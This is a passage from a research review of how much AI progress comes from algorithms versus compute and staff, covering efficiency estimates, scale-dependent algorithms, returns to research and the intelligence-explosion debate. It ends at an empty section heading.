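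If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues advise caution about the 22,000 figure because they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

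They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in prediction itself among its contributors. This method from game theory adds the contributors in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings. The table's compute figure is the sum of theirs for parameters and text, and its algorithms figure is the sum of theirs for the more efficient use of each.

| Comparison | Compute | Algorithms |
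|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Compute's share here is mostly higher than 58% because the Shapley calculation splits the improvement in prediction between compute and algorithms, while the earlier figure splits effective compute. A percentage for compute therefore means little unless the forecaster says what it is a percentage of.

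Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think faster growth in compute is a more likely explanation than falling returns to research. If algorithms improve threefold every year and compute growth rises from threefold to ninefold a year, the algorithms' share of effective compute growth falls from a half to a third, even though algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

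To test whether the rate of algorithmic progress itself changed, they estimated separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They could not detect smaller changes with this data, so they could have missed a moderate slowdown in algorithmic progress during those years.

### Later estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the ECI to estimate algorithmic progress from scores on 38 benchmarks instead of the loss in text prediction. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. After this effect was subtracted from the capability scores of the most capable models at each date, the remainder rose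 by 0.297 units a year. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms account for roughly half. The share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths, because algorithms plausibly contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step. The estimated improvement from algorithms is 4-fold a year using the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 family. Capability rose more slowly with compute in Llama 3.1, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why it rose more slowly. They trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

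They also get a higher figure, 9-fold a year, when they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. A developer with a very large budget can have the most capable model without having the most efficient algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon instead, and their central estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows roughly 3.3-fold a year. With a scale elasticity of 0.45, that requires roughly 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

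The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that other models have already reached, so it includes what they gain by learning from the leaders. It also includes gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which developers train it to follow instructions or to reason.

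In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, critics said the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress was too high. Developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute.

Epoch AI surveyed estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The survey author's best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The last column of the table below shows compute's share of effective compute growth if training compute grew fourfold a year.

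| Estimate | Models from | Algorithmic progress a year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5x | 1.9–37x | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Llama and leading models | 6x | 1–50x | 44% |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from several studies | 10x | 2–50x | 38% |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60x | not given | 25–33% |

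The table's first row covers only how well models predict text, while the last covers benchmark scores after post-training, so the change from top to bottom doesn't show that progress accelerated. Better training data can raise benchmark scores a great deal without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia.

Data can contribute a lot. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent model of similar ability that cost $73. The post's guess is that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), adjustments to the particular hardware and setup (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold).

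Developers spend billions of dollars a year on data, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who doesn't count this spending as a research input will attribute the progress it produces to higher productivity. If a developer then cut its data budget, the resulting slowdown would look like falling returns, even though the cause was a cut in inputs.

The estimates from past models may also be biased in a more basic way because, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, developers choose how much data to use. If developers with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data, models trained on more data would look only slightly better than the rest. Fitting the formula to these models would then underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to algorithms.

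Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. Whitfill compares the two kinds of evidence and makes a rough first estimate that studies like the 2024 one overstate the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about nine. The 2024 study's estimate of 2.7-fold a year would fall to about 1.1-fold if the correction applied to the whole result. Epoch AI concedes that this objection could be devastating, but still finds progress of several-fold a year plausible because different methods support it.

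### Algorithms that save more in larger runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The compute savings were small. A better way of normalising the numbers inside the network reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and a newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are, made less than 5% difference.

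Improvements also saved less compute together than their separate effects would imply. The separate savings from four of the changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but making all four at once saved only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for. Even with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the total saving at this small scale was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, raised it to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

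They then tested whether the savings grow with scale by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each type they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−s)

where 1.9 is the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. The exponent s was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gap.

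An algorithmic improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with training compute in this way. The smaller changes don't seem to be scale-dependent, since a Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and others led developers to make models too large for the amount of text. The 2022 paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones.

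Extending the curves to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives an estimate of the savings in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together they cut it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two savings depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of inventions might cut compute only about 20-fold.

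The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs for large runs, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

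The study doesn't cover post-training or anything invented after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the decade up to 2023 than about the latest progress.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison there is no algorithmic progress.

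### Dividing the credit

Suppose training compute rises 1,000-fold, and a new algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at the old scale and 10 at the new one. Matching the new model with the old algorithm would then take 10,000 times the original compute. The algorithm's share of that gain is a factor of 2 if the forecaster credits the algorithm first, and 10 if the forecaster credits the added compute first. The order matters in the same way when dividing a slowdown between two overlapping causes.

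| Order | Gain from the algorithm | Gain from compute | Algorithm's share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 2x | 5,000x | 7.5% |
| Compute first | 10x | 1,000x | 25% |
| Shapley average | 4.5x | 2,236x | 16% |

The disagreement is over a factor of 5 that appears only when the developer has both the new algorithm and the extra compute. Shapley averaging splits this factor evenly, but a forecaster can't use that split to predict what will happen if compute stops growing.

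Suppose the saving in this example grows smoothly with scale, by a factor of 1.71 for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer that already uses the algorithm and raises training compute tenfold a year would record algorithmic progress of 71% a year, even if its researchers found nothing new. If compute growth then slowed to twofold a year, recorded progress would fall to about 18%. An observer who saw that the researchers had stayed the same would conclude that research productivity had dropped by 70%. But the whole change is an input effect, because only the growth of compute has changed.

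Scale dependence adds a term to the residual:

recorded g_A = g_new + e × g_C

Here g_new is the progress that new algorithms bring at constant scale, and e is the percentage by which the advantage of existing algorithms grows when compute rises by 1%. In the example, e is about 0.23. If compute growth slows, the resulting fall in e × g_C should be attributed to inputs.

For Transformers compared with LSTMs, e is about 0.35 if the 63% a year corresponds to compute growth of 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use. At that value, a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would lower recorded algorithmic progress from, say, 3-fold to 2.4-fold a year, even if research did not change.

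Slower compute growth could also reduce the number of discoveries. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that developing and testing the most important past algorithms took large amounts of compute. Researchers limited to small runs could easily discard an algorithm that saves little or nothing at that scale. Lower g_new would then also be partly an input effect, caused by a shortage of compute for experiments.

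Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), however, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to forecast future progress, and as somewhat better evidence that a policy meant to slow algorithmic progress won't work unless it also limits compute.

### Measuring more often

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates measured algorithmic progress but argues that the effect on AI companies' own figures is probably small. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips. The answer depends on the returns to research, which look too high if measured algorithmic progress is inflated.

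He illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company that trains one model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The usual calculation divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵, which gives a 3.3-fold gain from better algorithms.

But the company used more compute in 2026, so this figure includes gains that the new algorithms deliver only at the larger scale. Davidson corrects for this by running the 2026 algorithms on 10²⁵ FLOP and asking how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. In this example, the usual method overstates the growth rate by about 30%, which is not negligible but is far less than the error from a comparison over a decade.

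The error shrinks further if the company measures every few months, because compute has less time to grow between measurements. Suppose the algorithm saves a factor of 2 at first and a factor of 10 once compute has risen 1,000-fold, and compute grows threefold a year. The company records a factor of 2.1 if it measures the saving three months after the discovery, and 2.6 if it waits a year. The algorithm then becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, so any later increase in its benefit counts as a gain from compute. Frequent measurement therefore gives nearly the same result as crediting the algorithm first.

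This is a good answer for companies that measure this way, but Davidson is guessing that they do. It doesn't help with published estimates such as those in Ho and colleagues (2024), which compare models over many years. It also doesn't make progress less dependent on compute. If compute growth slows, capability still grows more slowly, but the accounts now correctly show the loss as an input effect.

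Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check his argument. His corrected calculation requires the performance of new algorithms at the previous generation's compute and the scaling curve of the old algorithms. A forecaster studying a slowdown could use the same data to separate g_new from e × g_C. Without this data, an outsider who sees the residual shrink as compute growth slows can't tell how much of the decline comes from research.

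### Engineering that counts as compute

Some research doesn't appear in the residual because its effect is already counted in the compute figure. As developers connect more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other unless engineers reduce the delays. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if engineers succeed, utilisation stays about the same from year to year while training runs get bigger. An outsider then records fast growth in compute and no algorithmic progress from this work.

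For example, suppose a developer triples its number of chips and its engineers keep utilisation at 40%, so training compute triples. Without the engineers' work, utilisation might have fallen to 20%, and compute would have grown only 1.5-fold. On a log scale, their work accounts for 63% of the recorded growth in compute.

The opposite error is to count their work twice. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, including better ways of running models on the hardware. The post suggests that figures like his may overlap with the growth of compute. If utilisation falls from 60% to 40% on a larger cluster and engineers bring it back to 60%, a company might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who multiplies this gain by the growth in operations performed will count it twice, because those operations already reflect the restored utilisation.

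When engineers fail to keep up with the growing number of chips, the accounts lead readers to the wrong remedy. If the developer in the first example triples its chips again but utilisation drops from 40% to 20%, training compute grows only 1.5-fold, which appears in the accounts as a shortage of compute. But the developer bought all the chips it had planned to, and buying more might lower utilisation further.

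## How fast do the returns to AI research fall?

In the software fields with usable estimates, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by roughly 30% to 60%. More research input can offset this, and the amount needed depends on the returns to research, r, which is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more input. Most central estimates of r for AI software are between about 0.9 and 1.6, with wide uncertainty ranges.

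To explain a slowdown, a forecaster also needs separate values for the two exponents behind r. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to research input, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A forecaster whose λ is too high will attribute too much of a slowdown to a cut in research input and too little to falling returns.

### Four ways to estimate the returns

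Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of fitting the Jones law, g_A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, to data.

The simplest method is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of research input. Outside a steady state, this works fairly well only if input has risen throughout the period and λ is large, because the pace of progress then adjusts quickly to the input.

Log-linear regression takes logarithms of the law, which makes ln g_A a linear function of ln A and ln I. The fitted slopes estimate −β and λ. Measurements must be frequent enough that input barely changes between them. Efficiency must also rise from each measurement to the next, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use regression on that data.

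Maximum likelihood adds a random term to the law for progress in each period, then finds the values of β, λ and θ that make the actual record most probable. This method can handle bad years and sudden leaps, and it gives the best estimates when data are plentiful. But the forecaster has to choose the right kind of randomness. For example, researchers who work at the same time might share the same luck, or each might have their own. Erdil and colleagues find that this choice can change the estimates substantially.

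The Jones law has three unknowns, so finding them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, even without randomness. Many fields have fewer than four. Bayesian inference can still give an answer because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns that the forecaster chooses before seeing the data. The data then narrow this distribution. With very little data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can check whether the law fits the field.

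### Estimates for six fields

Erdil and colleagues had good data for computer chess. They studied the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, using 255 measurements of its playing strength. They counted a gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

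They had only one average growth rate for each of four other software fields, and they measured input by the number of people who published on each subject. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan within limits such as a budget. In reinforcement learning, a model is more efficient if it needs less practice.

| Field | Method | β | λ | r | r by dividing growth rates |
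|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Maximum likelihood | 5.4 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Computer chess | Maximum likelihood | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.825 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Bayesian | 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.4 (0.82–2.42) | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 (0.46–3.67) | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | Bayesian | 0.65 | 2.1 | 3.5 (1.28–6.90) | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | Bayesian | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 (0.25–3.10) | 1.5 |

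The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

In chess, dividing the growth rates gives an r almost three times too high. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and 55/23 is about 2.4. But if r is 0.825, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish was improving nearly three times as fast, so its developers were using up easy ideas faster than extra testing could compensate. The ratio method wrongly attributes this temporary extra growth to the growth in testing. It also attributes to testing a jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions.

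This casts some doubt on the Bayesian results. Erdil and colleagues' prior for r had a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed it to 0.82–2.42 for computer vision, partly because they chose a prior in which steady growth of both input and efficiency is the typical case. The ratio method relies on the same assumption, so the two methods nearly agree for computer vision and reinforcement learning. If these fields were also improving faster than they could sustain, as chess was, their true r would be lower than the values in the table.

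For the whole US economy, the record covers 66 years, but the data on researchers barely improve the fit. If research input had no effect (a λ of zero), an improvement this large would still turn up by chance about 13% of the time. This record therefore can't show that a fall in research effort would slow productivity growth. Research may still have an effect that these data can't detect. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 years contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three unrelated years would. The measure of input may also be wrong.

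The same test gives clearer results for chess, where the probability is 0.4% instead of 13%. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first four fifths of the record and used it to predict the rest. The version with research input made the remaining data about 16 times as probable as the version without it did. They still consider this fairly weak evidence, because contributors may run more tests when the program is already improving quickly.

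### Inputs that rise together

Research on language models has the same difficulty as the US economy, with two inputs instead of one. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the steady-state formula to estimate r for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the growth of compute at about 3.7-fold a year, judging by spending, and the growth of staff at 2.3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. In logarithms, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If compute has a weight of 0.67 and labour the remaining 0.33,

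r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85)

which is just over 0.95.

The weights have to be estimated from evidence other than the growth data, because very different weights fit that data equally well. The value of r is 0.85 if only compute matters and 1.3 if only staff matter. Both versions reproduce threefold progress every year, but if OpenAI stopped hiring and kept buying chips, progress would continue as before in the first case and keep slowing in the second. A third possibility is that much of the progress came from ideas published elsewhere, which would have arrived over time regardless of what OpenAI spent.

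Ho and Whitfill take the weights from OpenAI's budget. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal the percentage by which total research input rises when a company uses 1% more of that input. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of R&D, raises that share to about 75%. The compute weight of 0.67 is the average of the two estimates.

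Even this range may be too narrow. Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year's budget leaves up to $4.5 billion for experiments and other research. With the same $700 million of salaries, compute's share would be 87%. The estimate of r would fall only slightly, to 0.89, but labour's share would drop from 33% to 13%. A forecaster can therefore estimate r fairly well and still badly misjudge the effect of a hiring freeze.

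The estimate of algorithmic progress affects r more than the weights do. The 2024 study of language models gives an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which implies an r between 0.5 and 1.6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, which would make r too low as well. But it warns that those analyses also ignored algorithms whose benefit grows with scale. If the benefit of existing algorithms grows with scale as much as the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs did, and training compute grows fourfold a year, about 1.6-fold of the threefold yearly progress comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas. An r of 0.95 would then fall to about 0.53.

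Ho and Whitfill also tried using the number of published papers as the input. With this input, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But counting only papers on language leaves out some research relevant to language models. For example, transformers use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, and this idea owed much to computer vision research.

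Counting only one company's staff and chips has a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. But academics rarely have the compute to test ideas at frontier scale, so many of their ideas may be of little use to the leading developers.

### Can staff replace chips?

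The spending shares describe small changes. For large ones, a forecaster also needs the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimate it with the formula

F = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is the combined research input, K is experiment compute, L is labour and w is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a developer with enough researchers could in principle do without more chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

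The table shows what happens to research input when compute and labour start at the same level with equal weights.

| σ | Half the compute, same labour | Ten times the labour, same compute | Unlimited labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.73x | 4.6x | No limit |
| 1 | 0.71x | 3.2x | No limit |
| 0.89 | 0.70x | 2.9x | 325x |
| 0.83 | 0.70x | 2.8x | 32x |
| 0 | 0.50x | 1x | 1x |

For a moderate shortage of chips, σ makes little difference unless it is close to zero. It matters much more when AI agents multiply the supply of labour. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited number of extremely capable AI researchers would speed up software progress by no more than about 30-fold, a limit that still allows a large acceleration.

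Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the more companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the easier it probably is to substitute one for the other. In 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more research compute per employee. This makes σ 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

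But a researcher in 2024 needed far more compute than one in 2016 to test an idea on a model near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Computing operations became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not use researchers instead. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

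Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

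They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in the last row the first version gives 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. The finding that the two are substitutes therefore depends on how one calculates the price of compute.

The second version looks more stable partly because Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. They then tried to explain research compute per employee while controlling for training compute, so they had almost the same number on both sides of the equation, apart from the division by headcount. That the equation explains 98% of the variation is therefore not much evidence for this version.

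The idea behind the second version is still sensible, because a method that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one. If chips and researchers were strict complements in the first version's sense, the enormous growth of compute per researcher should have left most of that compute idle, unless each experiment also needed far more compute than before. A value of σ somewhat below 1 seems a reasonable working assumption, but these data can't confirm it.

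How easily AI agents can replace human researchers is a separate question from whether there is enough compute for experiments, because agents might one day do everything a human researcher does and still have to wait for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only the substitution of agents for human researchers and leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

### What the estimates imply for self-improvement

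The estimates also bear on Davidson's question of whether automated AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this requires r to be greater than 1 if σ is above 1, or r multiplied by labour's share to be greater than 1 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, it requires each advance to make the next one easier to find (a negative β), which they consider implausible.

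With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, r fails both of the first two tests. If σ is 1, the product is about 0.32, roughly a third of what self-sustaining acceleration would need. Naam calculates separately, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead concludes from the evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

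These estimates depend on weak data, and Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones law would hold if the number of AI researchers grew by orders of magnitude within a few years. Jones designed it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year.

### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Ho and Whitfill argue that forecasters have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Developers normally give more chips to the projects that look most promising, which would probably have gone well anyway, so estimates based on company records tend to exaggerate the effect of compute. Random budgets would remove this bias and make compute vary independently of staff and time.

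For example, if researchers with four times the compute and the same labour made twice as much progress, the pace would rise with the square root of compute. The exponent of 0.5 would equal λ multiplied by compute's share. A second experiment with randomly chosen team sizes would give λ multiplied by labour's share. If that product were 0.25, λ would be 0.75 and labour's share would be a third. Varying both inputs at once would show how far extra staff can substitute for compute. To estimate β, the experimenters would have to keep the teams working long enough for ideas to become harder to find.

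Another proposal is to test how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually work, researchers can do most of their searching in small runs, and a shortage of compute will slow them less. Gundlach and colleagues did a small test of this kind when they compared Transformers with LSTMs and found that the savings grew with scale.

Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think AI research less likely to cause a rapid acceleration, although AI systems may become good at producing and filtering data.

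Few organisations could run the most informative of these experiments, because only those that can pay for a frontier training run can test an idea at frontier scale. A developer would also have to leave some promising projects short of chips on purpose. In the forum discussion of the post, one commenter doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research and suggested studying what stops AI from automating particular tasks instead. Such studies would help predict how much research labour agents will supply, but they wouldn't show how much progress each unit of labour brings. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

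### Many agents at once

The value of λ matters more now that developers can run thousands of AI agents at the same time. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents add a lot of speed, because they can solve many separate problems at once, but little ability to solve harder problems. From the experiments he reviews, he concludes that the gain in ability is logarithmic or weaker. If it is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount.

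The difference from the usual models is large. If progress rises with the square root of the number of agents, doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 speeds it up by 41%. If it rises with the logarithm, the same doubling speeds it up by only 7.5%, about what a λ of 0.1 would give. Naam contrasts his results with a 2026 paper in which Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, close to Erdil and colleagues' central values for computer vision and reinforcement learning. But the 90% intervals for those values run from about 0.3 to more than 6, so the estimates give this assumption little support.

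If the gains from adding agents are logarithmic, a small speedup from extra agents is not evidence that ideas have become harder to find. A developer that lost half its agents would also barely slow down, so a cut in agents would be a poor explanation for a large slowdown.

Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the two follow a power law, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

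This is weak evidence about the returns to agents, because experiments also need chips. OpenAI's compute spending per employee rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, based on Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. If it has kept growing at a similar rate, a shortage of chips could explain the small increase in experiments. The agents may also have used many of the extra tokens to plan better experiments or analyse the results, which wouldn't show up in a count of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say extra agents would be less useful if there were too little compute for experiments or too few people for the parts of research that agents can't do.

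Naam's distinction between speed and difficulty also weakens his conclusion. The Jones law describes how quickly a field improves, and a field can improve quickly through many modest advances. If agents find a hundred small improvements in the time people need to find ten, algorithmic efficiency grows faster even if no agent can solve harder problems than before. Naam expects self-sustaining progress to need conceptual breakthroughs. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a different view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems have succeeded by working very persistently on easy problems that nobody had worked through. The same article reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and found that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Both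 views could be right, since a field may still have many easy problems even as their number shrinks.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in an 88-hour run. As Naam says, the number of agents does not show how much the additional ones contributed. To learn that, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with, say, 1,000 agents and see whether they solved the problem and, if so, how much longer they took.

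Agents may also be getting better at working together. *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that earlier attempts at teamwork between agents didn't go very well. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and with rewards for reaching goals together. Experiments with agents that lack this training may therefore understate what later teams can do. According to the article, large teams should achieve substantially more in a given time, "at least up to a point", but may be prone to groupthink.

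The tasks themselves set part of the limit. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents on tasks in which each step can start only after certain earlier steps are finished. If a project has 1,000 equally long steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is 50, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent. The paper scores each simulated team by the share of steps it completes and by the best result it finds. Extra agents could improve the first score much more than the second, a difference close to Naam's distinction between speed and difficulty.

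The standard Jones law predicts that, for any positive λ, a developer with enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much research effort a field can use at once. Trammell's model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

This limit could change over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know both how quickly technology increases the supply of research effort and how quickly it improves the ability to use more of that effort at once. For example, a better way of dividing work among agents would let the same number make faster progress. This counts as a productivity effect in the accounts, even though its main result may be to make more agents worth running.

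## What would slower growth in compute or staff do to forecasts?

According to the most direct model of the question, halving the growth rate of compute would make the time horizons of AI agents grow about half as fast. Halving the growth rate of staff would slow that growth by only a few per cent. Both results depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress comes mainly from experiment compute, and there is little direct evidence for that assumption.

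### Why the time horizon follows compute

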